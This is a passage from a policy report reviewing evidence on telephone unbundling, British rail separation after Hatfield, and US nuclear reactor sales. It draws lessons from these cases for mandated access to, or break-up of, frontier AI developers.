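Hausman and Sidak had reached a similar conclusion about the United States, Britain, New Zealand, Canada and Germany. In the United States, the number of lines that entrants resold fell from almost 5.4 million in 2000 to under 3.5 million by mid-2002, while the number of unbundled elements they rented rose from 1.5 million to 11.5 million. Entrants had mostly switched from one rented product to another that was cheaper or more flexible. By June 2003 they had 14.7 per cent of telephone lines. When a court ruled against the FCC's sharing rules in 2004, two of the largest entrants,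 AT&T and MCI, announced that they would withdraw from the residential market.

Hausman and Sidak blame the way regulators applied the theory, saying they neither made entrants keep their promises to build nor credibly committed to ending cheap access. Their evidence on incumbents is less persuasive. Incumbents' capital spending did fall in all five countries, but the data end around 2003, soon after the telecoms boom collapsed. Deutsche Telekom's investment in its fixed network peaked at €3.83 billion in 2001 and fell to €1.6 billion in 2003, and the end of the boom alone could explain that fall. Its competitors accounted for 47 per cent of the €18.5 billion invested in German telecoms networks between 2001 and 2003, so at least some were building. One of those competitors, Arcor, was majority-owned by Vodafone, which commissioned the study.

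### Faster service over old wires

British data show a benefit that asset values would not reflect. *Unbundling the incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2014) tracked competition from 2005 to 2009 at each of the more than 5,500 local exchanges of BT, the former state monopoly, and analysed about a million speed tests that customers ran in 2009. It adjusted for the customer's distance from the exchange, which strongly affects speed over copper, and for time of day and type of area.

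| Type of provider | Speed compared with BT's own service |
|---|---|
| Entrant renting the unbundled loop | 18.6% faster |
| Entrant reselling BT's bitstream service | 16.9% slower |
| Cable company with its own network | 76% faster |

Entrants that controlled their own equipment could install newer technology. One of them, O2, offered connections 66 per cent faster than BT's. Bitstream entrants depended on BT to run the connection, and some accused BT of slowing their lines. The slower speeds may instead reflect the difficulty of coordinating two companies on one line.

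BT's customers did not get faster service where entrants arrived, because BT offered the same products across the country. In the early years, broadband take-up was about 2.5 percentage points higher at exchanges with an unbundled entrant, but the difference later disappeared and even turned negative. Additional entrants did not always improve service. The first at an exchange brought the largest gain in speed, and each additional one brought less, perhaps because of congestion. Orange had operational problems with its unbundled lines and handed the service back to BT in 2010. Orange also sponsored an academic chair that helped fund the research, but it was an entrant in Britain and the incumbent in France, so it is unclear which result would have suited it.

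A downstream firm with a right to query a frontier model resembles a bitstream reseller, because neither can fix faults in the system it rents. A right to fine-tune the model or hold its weights would be closer to unbundling, because the firm could itself make the model safer or less safe.

### Why the results differ for fibre

Unbundled copper lines had already been built, so an access order could discourage their owner from maintaining or upgrading them but could not deter their construction. Fibre lines still had to be built, and a company deciding whether to build them had to consider both the rules for sharing the new lines and the competition from cheap copper.

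Bourreau, Grzybowski and Hasbi (2019), in *Unbundling the Incumbent and Deployment of High-Speed Internet*, show why competition on the copper network could encourage or discourage upgrades. A company will upgrade if doing so would raise its profit by at least the cost of the upgrade. More competitors on the old network reduce its profit whether or not it upgrades. Lower profit after upgrading makes the upgrade less attractive, but lower profit from the old service means the company has less to lose by replacing it. In their model, competition encourages the upgrade if the new technology is much better than the old one, and discourages it if the improvement is modest.

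French data supported the view that access obligations discourage investment. Bourreau, Grzybowski and Hasbi examined more than 36,000 municipalities and found that those with more competitors using the incumbent's unbundled lines had less coverage at speeds of 30 megabits per second or above in 2015. They adjusted for entrants' tendency to choose attractive places, which would otherwise distort the comparison.

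Briglauer, Cambini and Grajek (2018), in *Speeding Up the Internet*, measured investment in 27 EU countries by counting fibre lines, whereas Grajek's earlier work with Röller had relied on company accounts. A 1 per cent rise in the price of renting copper lines was associated with 8.4 to 10.6 per cent more fibre lines from the incumbent. The percentages are large partly because incumbents started with almost no fibre. A duty to share the fibre itself largely eliminated the incumbents' incentive to build it. Cable companies, which had no duty to share, seemed unaffected by either rule, and by the end of 2014 they owned 43 per cent of the EU's fibre lines, slightly more than the incumbents.

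Results from other countries are less uniform. Bourreau, Grzybowski and Hasbi summarise a study of Japan which estimated that unbundling reduced new fibre construction by 24 per cent. The reduction came from entrants, while the incumbent kept building. Another study found that BT built more fibre in Britain after the regulator relaxed its wholesale broadband rules in some areas. The FCC ended most American broadband unbundling in 2003. Its chairman, Michael Powell, objected to one part of the decision because he thought competition over shared copper lines would have pushed incumbents to lay fibre sooner.

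Overall, the evidence supports the view of Briglauer, Cambini and Grajek (2015) that access rules had worked reasonably well for copper but needed rethinking for fibre. Like the copper network, a trained AI model already exists, so an order to share it comes too late to deter the developer from training it. But copper lines last for decades, while a frontier model may lead for only a few months. A permanent access rule would therefore mostly affect models that developers have yet to train, for which the evidence from fibre is more relevant.

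### Reliability after AT&T and BT were separated

The 1984 break-up of AT&T was a more drastic remedy than unbundling. To settle an antitrust case, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional groups. It kept its long-distance network and its equipment factories, and the settlement barred the regional groups from both businesses. The settlement also required these groups to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, because a threat to the whole network would no longer be one company's responsibility.

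Serious failures followed a few years later. In January 1990 a software fault spread through AT&T's long-distance switches and blocked about half of the calls on its network for nine hours. In June 1991 millions of customers around Washington and in Los Angeles lost much of their telephone service on the same day. Different regional companies served the two areas, but both had bought signalling equipment from DSC Communications. DSC had changed a few lines of its software and had not fully tested the change because it was small.

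The break-up was not to blame for all of this. The 1990 failure began and spread inside a single company, and telephone networks by then relied on software that could carry a fault from one switch to another within seconds. The 1991 failures are more relevant to a horizontal break-up of AI developers, because separate ownership did not protect the two networks from a flaw in software they shared. Two successor developers that began with copies of one model would likewise inherit the same faults.

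Regulators responded by addressing reliability directly, without changing the new industry structure. In 1992 the FCC began requiring telephone companies to report large outages that lasted half an hour or more. It also set up a Network Reliability Council, in which competing carriers and their suppliers examined the causes of failures and recommended precautions. Under the old Bell System, much of this information could have been shared within one company.

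Britain chose functional separation. In 2005, after entrants had repeatedly complained that BT favoured its own retail business, BT agreed with Ofcom, the communications regulator, to put its local network in a separate division called Openreach. Nardotto and colleagues report that the regulator received no further claims of discrimination between 2005 and 2014, when they were writing. Equal treatment did not guarantee good service, because Openreach could be equally slow to repair every company's lines, and customers would often blame the company that billed them. In 2014, after complaints about delays, Ofcom set minimum standards for how quickly Openreach had to repair faults and install lines.

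Fibre investment is harder to connect with the separation. More than ten years after BT created Openreach, only about 2 per cent of British premises could get fibre all the way to the building. In 2017 BT agreed to turn Openreach into a legally distinct company. Construction then accelerated, and in 2021 Openreach was aiming to reach 25 million premises by the end of 2026. But rivals were also building fibre by then, and Ofcom said that year that it did not expect to impose cost-based prices on the new lines for at least ten years. Any of these changes could have encouraged Openreach to build, and Ofcom's statement addresses the problem in the worked example above.

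### Which findings concern quality?

Grajek and Röller's asset values and the counts of fibre lines measure capacity, or how much network the companies built. The British speed tests, the American outages and Openreach's repair times measure quality. The French coverage figures reflect both, since faster lines improve quality but require network upgrades. The evidence on quality matters more for AI, because a developer can double its computing power or its customers without making its models any safer.

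The strongest evidence that access obligations did harm concerns capacity, while their clearest benefit was better quality, in the form of faster British broadband. This is mildly encouraging for safety, but customers notice a faster connection, and they don't notice most of the precautions that matter in AI. The telephone evidence on precautions of that kind is limited to a few outages and some repair standards, which is too little to establish whether mandated access or separation made companies more or less careful.

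## What did separating track from trains do to railway safety?

Rail passengers cannot tell whether the track is cracking, so track maintenance resembles the hidden precautions that matter in AI more closely than broadband speed does. The best evidence comes from Britain, which separated track from trains in the 1990s more thoroughly than other members of the European Union. Its inspectors had recorded fatal accidents for decades, so researchers could compare the railway's safety before and after the separation.

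### From one railway to a hundred companies

Until 1994 the state-owned British Rail ran the trains and maintained the track. Its engineers and operating staff worked in different departments, but they could consult the same research centre, and one chairman was ultimately accountable for the safety of the whole railway. From April 1994 the government divided British Rail into about 100 organisations and privatised them (Evans, 2007, *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*).

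| Company | Role in the late 1990s |
|---|---|
| Railtrack | Owned the track and signals. Private shareholders owned it from May 1996. |
| Maintenance contractors, such as Balfour Beatty | Inspected and repaired the track for Railtrack. |
| Rolling-stock companies | Bought trains and leased them out. |
| Train operators | Ran passenger services under franchises that they won by bidding. |

Andrew Evans, a professor of transport risk at Imperial College London, later set out the dangers of such a change in *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), a review for the OECD's International Transport Forum. Companies may leave a task undone because each thinks another is responsible for it, and warnings may not reach the company that needs them. New firms may lack experience, and private owners may cut safety spending to raise profits. Established operators may also call newcomers unsafe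 to keep them out, and an AI developer that had to serve its rivals would be tempted to do the same.

Contracts replaced dealings between departments. Train operators paid Railtrack to use the track, and Railtrack compensated them when track faults delayed their trains. This gave Railtrack a reason to keep trains punctual. But slowing trains over track that might be unsafe also delays them, so imposing a speed limit cost Railtrack money immediately, while the benefit was a lower chance of an accident that might never have happened anyway.

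### The rail at Hatfield

In January 1999 a fault was found in a rail near Hatfield, north of London. The problem was rolling contact fatigue, in which repeated pressure from wheels opens small cracks that grow until the rail breaks. British Rail's researchers had studied it in the 1970s. *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, a case study by the engineering professor Kemp, describes a December 1999 letter warning that Railtrack's standard for maintaining the line did not adequately guard against such fatigue.

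The following April, a Railtrack manager wrote to Balfour Beatty about a series of unrepaired defects between London and Doncaster that "could lead to a derailment". Balfour Beatty replied that Railtrack had compiled the list without the latest records and that little of the work was still outstanding, The Independent reported. At about that time, a new rail arrived at the site and lay beside the defective one for six months. Railtrack scheduled the replacement for November.

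An inspector looked at the old rail in the week before the crash. Railtrack also tested its rails with ultrasound, but BreakingNews.ie reported that investigators doubted those tests were designed to find cracks of this kind. Trains continued to run over the rail at full speed.

On 17 October 2000 the rail broke into more than 300 pieces under an express travelling from London to Leeds at 185 kilometres an hour. The locomotive and the first two coaches stayed on the track, but the rest of the train derailed, and the buffet car hit two of the structures holding up the overhead wires. Four people in the buffet car died, and more than 70 people were injured.

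Two days later Railtrack imposed 81 emergency speed limits after finding similar cracks in rails of various ages, including some in use for less than a year. The trade magazine Railway Gazette objected that the disruption would drive passengers onto the roads, where more than twice as many people died on an average day as had died at Hatfield. Replacing the suspect rails took over two years, according to *Remembering Hatfield*, a retrospective by RSSB, the railway industry's safety body.

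Smith (2004) calculated in *Are Britain's railways costing too much?* that the industry's annual spending rose by £2.9 billion, or 47 per cent after inflation, between the last financial year before the crash and 2001/02. Compensation and other payments between Railtrack and the train operators also rose sharply. Railtrack entered administration, a form of insolvency, in October 2001, and Network Rail took over a year later.

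Railtrack's shareholders therefore had a very strong financial reason to prevent a crash like this one. In terms of the safety-spending model, the company bore a large share of the harm. But that financial reason could influence its spending only if its managers understood the risk, and many did not.

### Separation, contracting out or bad management?

Much of what went wrong at Hatfield was ordinary bad management that could also have occurred on a unified railway. Railtrack and its contractor knew about a defect and had a new rail ready, but they neither fitted it nor slowed the trains. According to The Independent, prosecutors at the later trial said a speed limit would have prevented the accident. They also said that inspectors had found about 200 faults in the first 43 miles out of London, and that following the rules would have meant closing King's Cross station.

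Contracting out maintenance made problems harder to correct. Railtrack had passed much of British Rail's engineering knowledge to its contractors, so few of its own staff could judge their work. The manager responsible for quality standards in the area told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety." The track also needed far more maintenance than the government had expected at privatisation or Railtrack had budgeted for in its contract with Balfour Beatty.

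Two later derailments show that ending contracting out did not by itself ensure that maintenance staff knew what to look for. At Potters Bar in May 2002, seven people died when a set of points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks, failed after Railtrack's contractors had maintained it badly. Network Rail then took maintenance back from its contractors. In February 2007 another set of points failed at Grayrigg, killing one person. The judge who sentenced Network Rail found "serious and multiple deficiencies" in its own inspection and maintenance, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales (2012). Accident investigators concluded that Network Rail had not fully understood the bars that hold points in position, as reported in SHP Online's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment*.

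Separating track from trains probably made the cracks harder to prevent. Cracking depends on the rail, but also on the size and shape of the wheels, the suspension and the way the train accelerates and brakes. Kemp argues that track and train engineers needed to agree on a compromise between these, but strict commercial contracts stopped them from meeting to do so. No single company below the government was responsible for the result. He concedes, however, that British Rail had never managed this well and had not asked its own train designers to consider rolling contact fatigue. Separation also does not explain why a rail with a known fault stayed in use for 21 months.

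In the findings that Kemp quotes, the inquiry does not attribute the missing speed limit to the delay payments. The payments may have influenced Railtrack's decisions, but this remains a suspicion.

A collision at Southall in west London in September 1997 was a clearer failure of coordination between track and train companies. An express was running with its warning system switched off, and its operator had not told Railtrack or the signaller. The signaller let a freight train cross the express's path, the express driver missed the warning signals, and seven people died. Separating cloud companies from AI developers would create a similar division. Protecting a model's weights from theft requires both a secure data centre and secure software, so each company would have to tell the other when one of its protections was out of use.

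### British Rail's record as a yardstick

The journalist Christian Wolmar argued in 2001 that Hatfield and a worse crash at Ladbroke Grove would not have happened under British Rail. Evans considers this plausible but impossible to prove. He also points out that studying individual crashes makes any reorganisation look bad, because it covers the accidents that happened afterwards but not the ones the reorganisation prevented, which nobody can identify.

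Evans instead compared total accidents after privatisation with the number expected if British Rail's accident rates had kept falling at the same pace. Those rates had been falling for decades as equipment and management improved. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) describes the method, which assumes that the average number of accidents in year *t* is *A*·*k*·e^(*rt*), where *k* is the distance trains travelled that year, *A* sets the overall level and *r* is the yearly rate of change. Evans estimated *A* and *r* from British Rail's record, mostly from 1967 to 1993, and extended the curve over the first nine or ten years after privatisation.

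| Type of accident | British Rail's yearly trend | Expected after privatisation | Actual | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a person struck by a train | −3.6% | 319 | 209 | −110 (26) |
| Fatal collisions, derailments and overruns | −5.0% | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 (5.0) |
| Fatal collisions with road vehicles | −1.5% | 43.5 | 28 | −15.5 (11.4) |
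| Significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | −4.3% | 1,146 | 915 | −231 (55) |

The privatised railway did better than the yardstick on all four measures. Only the first and last differences are statistically significant. The other two are less than about twice their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance. Evans concludes that there is no evidence that privatisation made the railway less safe, but he does not credit it with the improvement.

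One figure was worse than expected. Collisions, derailments and overruns killed 59 people, rather than the expected 39.6. More than half of them died at Ladbroke Grove in west London on 5 October 1999, when a local train passed a red signal and hit an express almost head-on, killing 31. The average fatal train accident killed about four people, and only three from 1967 to 2003 killed more than 30, so one such crash can distort a ten-year total. The excess of 19.4 deaths is smaller than its standard error of 28.9.

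Evans sees no specific link between privatisation and the death toll at Ladbroke Grove, because British Rail would have been running the same types of train. This is a good reason not to blame privatisation for the severity of the crash, but it leaves open whether British Rail would have prevented the crash.

### What ten years of accidents can reveal

Nine fatal train accidents against an expected 10.8 is weak evidence of safety. The count of nine has a standard error of 3 because of chance, and the expected figure has a standard error of 4 because British Rail's trend is uncertain, which gives a combined standard error of 5. An increase would have been statistically significant only if there had been roughly ten more accidents than expected, almost double the number. If privatisation had doubled the rate of fatal train accidents, there would have been only about an even chance of detecting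 it in ten years of data.

The 915 significant train accidents give a much more precise result, a fifth below the trend. They are a good guide to the risk of disaster only if small and large accidents have the same causes. Broken rails are a reason for some caution. According to Railway Gazette, they had been increasing relative to train mileage since 1989, five years before privatisation, and rose rapidly in 1998/99. The rail regulator called this "clear evidence of failing asset management" in August 1999. Broken rails, which caused the fatal Hatfield crash, were therefore becoming more common while the total number of accidents stayed below the trend, and the regulator identified the problem more than a year before the crash.

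Better technology also complicates the comparison. After Ladbroke Grove, the industry installed a system that automatically brakes a train if it passes a red signal. Missed red signals had caused about four fatal accidents a decade, and Evans (2010) found none after 1999. A unified British Rail might have installed the same system. But automatic braking cannot explain the whole improvement, because accidents it could not have prevented also fell, from 16 in 1967–1971 to four in 1992–1996 and one in 1997–2001 (Evans 2020, *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*).

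The safety regulator, the Railway Inspectorate, also grew, from about 35 staff for most of the 1980s to 71 just before privatisation and 186 by 2002. Serious accidents in the late 1980s and growing public concern account for some of this growth, but Evans attributes most of it to the larger number of companies and documents that inspectors had to check. Because the inspectorate grew so much, we cannot tell from his results how safe the divided railway would have been with an inspectorate of the old size.

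The effect of separation cannot be isolated, because privatisation, contracting out and the division of track from trains all came within a few years of each other. The period after Railtrack collapsed is more informative. Network Rail replaced rails and ground them more intensively than either of its predecessors, helped by a 200 per cent increase in subsidy. Track and trains remained separate, yet fatal collisions and derailments fell from 1.2 per billion train-kilometres in 1997–2001 to 0.4 in each of the next two five-year periods. There were none from 2008 to the end of 2019. A separated railway can evidently be very safe if it has enough money and expertise, though a reunited one might have been as safe for less money.

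### How little other countries can add

Evans's 2010 review for the International Transport Forum found usable evaluations of railway restructuring in only three countries. Japan privatised its national railway in 1987 and had 331 train accidents over the next 20 years, compared with the 452 expected from the earlier trend, but the difference is not statistically significant. American studies found that deaths fell after the government relaxed its control of railway prices around 1980. The evaluations found no evidence that safety deteriorated in any of the three countries.

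However, only Britain had separated track from trains, so the review contains only one relevant case. Evans also wrote the British and Japanese studies, so the review does not independently confirm them.

The American results are more relevant to price regulation. Ian Savage, whom Evans cites, blamed financial difficulties for the railroads' neglect of their track in the 1960s. Heavier freight cars and broken rails led to a sharp rise in derailments in that decade. Once the railroads could set their own prices, their finances improved, which allowed them to invest more. Savage gives part of the credit to a federal safety regulator with new powers, which ensured that they did. Without the regulator, the railroads might not have spent as much on safety.

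Evidence from other industries is just as scarce. Evans reports that researchers searched for studies of how privatisation affected health and safety in any industry in any OECD country since 1945. They found more than 13,000 possible titles but only 11 usable studies, and concluded that much of the debate had taken place in "an empirical void". Governments considering a separation of AI companies have even less evidence, because there is no long record of AI disasters from which to project a trend. Nuclear power stations offer a larger sample because their operators record many lesser faults.

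### Repairing the safety system

Britain had expected safety problems and prepared for them with safety cases, documents in which a company identifies the hazards of its work and explains how it will control them. A regulator or other reviewer must accept the safety case before the company may operate. The Inspectorate approved Railtrack's safety case, and Railtrack approved those of the train operators. Some AI developers have since adopted safety cases.

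This arrangement might have worked if Railtrack had stayed in public ownership, as the government originally expected. After 1996, however, a private company was judging the safety of its own customers. Railtrack could gain from approving a customer too readily, or use safety as an excuse to obstruct one. From 2000 the Inspectorate approved the operators' safety cases itself. Requiring AI developers to vet the downstream firms they must serve would create the same conflict of interest.

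Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into Ladbroke Grove, proposed two independent bodies. One of them, the industry-funded Rail Safety and Standards Board, took over writing common safety standards in 2003. These had been internal documents at British Rail and then rules that Railtrack imposed on other companies. The board also monitors risks across the railway and manages research, which no single company had much reason to pay for after the break-up.

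The Rail Accident Investigation Branch, which began work in 2005, investigates accidents and near misses without assigning blame, so that staff have less reason to hide mistakes. It opened about 45 investigations a year at first, whereas the Inspectorate had published about eight accident reports a year before privatisation. The branch can recommend changes but cannot compel anyone to make them, as its *Annual Report 2005* acknowledged.

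Cullen also wanted to keep safety regulation apart from economic regulation because he considered them "fundamentally different", but the government combined them in 2006 in the Office of Rail Regulation, now the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). A combined regulator can weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit, but it may also come under pressure to sacrifice safety for lower prices. Evans found too little data to say which arrangement works better.

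### Bringing track and trains back together

The British government is now reversing the separation. It plans to create Great British Railways, a public body that will run the track, most passenger trains and the timetable. In its *Railways Bill factsheet* (2025) on the new body's accountability, the government promises to end the "blame culture and competing interests" of the present system. Full Fact's *Has the government brought the railways into public ownership?* (2025, since updated) reports that six passenger operators had moved into public ownership under a separate law by October 2026, and that two more were due to follow within six months.

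The bill to create Great British Railways was still before Parliament in November 2026, and the rail minister did not expect it to pass until early 2027. In *A better railway ahead?*, Wolmar (2026) welcomes the change but warns that reorganising a railway is itself a risk to safety.

Freight companies and some passenger operators will still need to use the track. Great British Railways will decide who gets access and what they pay, even though it will run trains that compete with theirs. ORR's *Access and use of the network* explains that the regulator will no longer approve access contracts or set charges, although it will hear appeals. The bill does not directly change health and safety regulation, which ORR (2026) lists among the functions it will keep. Britain is thus giving up structural separation and much of the regulator's control over access prices, but keeping an outside safety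 regulator.

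## What did splitting up electricity companies do to reliability and nuclear safety?

Britain separated its whole railway at once, so researchers could compare it only with its own past. American electricity reform was less uniform. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to companies that compete to sell power and kept the other 55. Both groups had the same safety regulator, so researchers can use the unsold reactors to estimate what would have happened to the others without a sale. Of the industries with a record of separation, electricity comes closest to moving a hazardous technology into a competitive market.

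### Opening the wires to rival generators

For most of the twentieth century, one utility generated the electricity in its territory, carried it over high-voltage lines and delivered it to homes. A regulator set prices that covered the utility's running costs and a return on its investment. A rival with a cheaper power station could not reach customers without the utility's lines.

In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, required the owners of transmission lines to carry rivals' electricity on the same terms as their own. Several states went further and pressed utilities to sell their power stations. More than 300 stations changed hands between 1998 and 2002.

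*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) describes how the European Union separated electricity networks from power stations in stages. A 1996 directive set minimal rules on access to the grid. By July 2004 member states had to put their networks into legally distinct companies, though one parent could still own both the network and the power stations. A 2009 directive required the grid to have either a different owner from the power stations or an independent manager. Benson warns that companies with a common parent may still behave as one, for example by running their own power stations ahead of a competitor's.

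An independent system operator has no such motive, because it owns no power stations. It runs transmission lines that belong to other companies. Generators tell it how much they can produce and at what price, and it accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand, skipping any that would overload a line. It must also keep supply and demand in balance from second to second, so it orders power stations to adjust their output when something fails. Reactors have very low fuel costs, so their offers are among the first accepted and they run whenever they can.

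Rivals gained the right to use other companies' wires, but not to operate their reactors. An order to open a frontier model would let outsiders use the hazardous technology itself. We can therefore learn about separation and competition from the reactor evidence, but little about mandated access to models.

### What happened to the reactors that utilities sold

Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that the reactors that were sold increased their output by about 10 per cent, mainly through shorter outages. They valued the extra electricity at $2.5 billion a year.

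In a 2011 draft of the paper, Davis and Wolfram explain the method. They collected the monthly output of all 103 reactors from 1970 to 2009 and estimated the equation

*Y*(*i*,*t*) = *β*·*S*(*i*,*t*) + *γ*·*X*(*i*,*t*) + *δ*(*i*) + *ω*(*t*) + *ε*(*i*,*t*).

*Y* is the output of reactor *i* in month *t*, as a percentage of the output it was designed for. *S* is 1 if the reactor has been sold and 0 otherwise, and *X* is the reactor's age. *δ* accounts for permanent differences between reactors, *ω* accounts for anything that affected all of them in a given month, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. So *β* measures how much more the sold reactors improved than the unsold ones. It was about 10 percentage points, when unsold reactors were averaging 87 per cent.

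Reactors' daily status reports to the regulator, which Davis and Wolfram analysed for 1999 to 2009, help to explain the gain.

| Measure | Estimated change after a sale |
|---|---|
| Days in operation | 13–14 more per year, which cut time out of service by about a third |
| Average length of an outage | 30% shorter, but not statistically significant |
| Maximum licensed power | Up by nearly 2%, but not statistically significant |
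| Power level while running | No clear change |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns | 30% fewer, but not quite statistically significant |

The new owners therefore ran their reactors for more hours, but not at higher power. Davis and Wolfram attribute the improvement to how the owners earned money. When a utility's reactor stood idle, the utility ran a more expensive power station, and the regulator usually let it pass the cost on to customers. An independent owner with an idle reactor lost the sales. Picker (2011) summarizes the research in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* and writes that the cost of poor performance moved "from ratepayers to shareholders".

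Utilities might have sold the reactors that were about to improve anyway. Ten reactors had shut down for a year or more between 1996 and 1998 after inspectors found dozens of problems, and seven of them were later sold. Leaving out these long outages made the estimated gain smaller, but it remained large and statistically significant. This kind of selection is also less likely because states, not individual plant managers, usually decided whether to sell. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney 2019) found the same effect with more years of data.

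The sales also concentrated the industry. In the mid-1990s the average reactor's operator ran fewer than three other reactors, but by 2009 it ran more than six others. A company with many reactors can employ its own refuelling specialists and apply lessons from one plant at the next. Davis and Wolfram estimated that each additional reactor under the same operator raised a reactor's output by about half a percentage point, though the estimate was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Consolidation explained little of the overall gain, but because American reactors moved into larger companies as they left their utilities, their record cannot show what a horizontal break-up of AI developers would do.

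### Did the reactors become safer?

Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money, while others expected better management. Catherine Hausman (not the Hausman who wrote about telephone unbundling with Sidak) also compared sold and unsold reactors in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). She measured how safety changed in each group, adjusting for differences in reactor size and technology.

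In her summary of the work, Hausman reports improvements on four measures: unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. She describes the estimates as noisy because unsafe events are rare. The improvement is more impressive because the sold reactors also ran for more hours, so there was more time for something to go wrong.

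Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods. The effect of a sale became much smaller and less statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply to their criticisms, but a safety benefit that depends on two particular years is not firmly established. A graph in the draft by Davis and Wolfram also gives reason for caution, because it shows emergency shutdowns falling steadily across the industry, with little visible difference between sold and unsold reactors.

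The evidence that safety did not get worse is stronger. Davis and Wolfram ruled out an increase of more than about 5 per cent in emergency shutdowns, even though the new owners seem to have cut staff. Average employment fell by 18 per cent at six sold plants, compared with about 6.5 per cent at 24 plants that utilities kept. None of these studies can measure the risk of a meltdown, because meltdowns are too rare, just as major train crashes were too rare for ten years of accident data to reveal much about their risk. They all rely on the assumption that plants with fewer small faults are also less likely to have a disaster.

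### When safety pays for itself

A typical plant with two reactors can produce 2,000 megawatts. At the wholesale price of $60 per megawatt-hour that Davis and Wolfram used, it sells $120,000 of electricity an hour, and the fuel costs about $14,000. An independent owner therefore loses roughly $2.5 million for each day the plant is out of service, or $76 million a month.

Suppose better maintenance would cut the yearly chance of a month-long shutdown from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The independent owner would expect to save $3.8 million a year, so it would willingly pay $2 million for the maintenance. A utility that recovers its costs from customers whether or not the reactor shuts down has much less reason to do so. Many of the faults that stop a reactor could also start an accident, so maintenance done to protect sales also makes accidents less likely.

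The safety-spending model can include this effect. If an accident costs the owner *L* in lost sales as well as its share *b* of the harm *H*, the owner keeps spending on safety until −*p*′(*s*)·(*L* + *b*·*H*) = 1, so a large *L* can make up for a small *b*. *L* was close to zero under traditional utility regulation, and it would also be close to zero under an access price that repaid a developer's costs however badly its model performed.

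But *L* matters only for precautions that prevent interruptions. An AI developer loses sales when its service crashes, so it has a strong commercial reason to keep its servers running. It may lose no sales when a thief copies its model's weights, or when a customer secretly uses the model to plan an attack, because the model still works for everyone else. Unless the theft or attack becomes public, customers have no reason to leave.

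Lost sales can even discourage a company from taking a precaution that requires it to stop work. Staff can inspect some parts of a reactor only when it is shut down. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American safety regulator, wanted reactors at risk of cracking to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility company, persuaded it to let the Davis-Besse reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure.

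FirstEnergy had not yet moved Davis-Besse out of its utility business, so reactor sales did not cause the plant's safety problems. FirstEnergy faced the same incentive as Railtrack did when it considered slowing trains over rails that might be unsafe. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it considers delaying a release to finish testing.

The long life of a reactor also makes its owner more careful, because an owner that expects decades of profit has a lot to lose from a serious accident. Hausman warns that her findings may not apply to a plant about to close, whose owner might skip repairs. Davis and Weber (2025) explain in *Does Regulation Distort Exit Decisions?* that utilities have less reason to close plants because regulation shields them from falling prices. A frontier model may earn most of its money within a year, so its developer has little future profit from that model to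 protect. The developer's reputation lasts longer and may be a better safeguard.

### The regulator behind the result

Hausman's explanation depends on a regulator that can turn a risk to the public into a loss for the owner by shutting down an unsafe plant. Without such a regulator, an owner could keep selling electricity from a reactor with a dangerous but hidden fault, and *L* would be small again. Hausman says strict rules would still be necessary, because the law limits what owners must pay after a catastrophe.

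When the sales began, the NRC already had this power and inspectors who worked at the plants every day. In 2000, while the sales were under way, it introduced a new inspection system that rated plants on their performance and concentrated on the largest risks. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a policy group, describes the change as a response to complaints that the previous rules distracted companies from significant safety problems. The new system applied to sold and unsold reactors alike, so it probably doesn't account for the difference between them. But it may have helped both groups become safer, and it may have made the new owners more careful than they would otherwise have been.

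Inspectors' skill appears to matter as well as their presence. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that the NRC tends to send less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised staff scores in emergency training by only 0.3 percentage points, but the paper calculates that this would save the industry $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue. An earlier version also found more safety incidents at distant plants. The California television station KEYT has reported that the government could reduce nuclear inspections. If it does, the American record will become a less reliable guide even to nuclear power.

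Liability for nuclear accidents was also unusual. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a reactor buys a fixed amount of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors contribute to a common fund, up to a limit. The economist Anthony Heyes argues that the Act has largely removed individual operators' liability for damage outside their plants. This lowers *b*, but the common fund gives every owner a financial interest in how carefully the others behave. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. AI developers share a hazard too but have no comparable fund, so each has less reason to pay for checks on its competitors.

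Finally, reactor technology was mature. The average output of American reactors had risen from 61 per cent of design capacity in the 1970s to 92 per cent in the 2000s, largely because engineers had spent decades finding and correcting faults. The new owners could raise profits by applying known methods more diligently. AI developers can do the same for ordinary security, but nobody yet has an established procedure for making a highly capable model safe, so stronger incentives will achieve less until researchers find one.

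Results from other countries suggest that competition alone is not enough to improve reliability much. Benson examined 552 reactors worldwide and found that reliability clearly improved after restructuring only in the United States and Canada. Elsewhere it improved modestly or not at all. These results are preliminary. Benson also made an early attempt at a method that better isolates cause and effect, which suggested smaller gains, perhaps none, but he did not trust the code.

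| Country | Share of potential output available, 2009–2018 | Share lost to unplanned problems |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 90.8% | 1.9% |
| France | 75.4% | 8.9% |
| United Kingdom | 74.6% | 13.3% |

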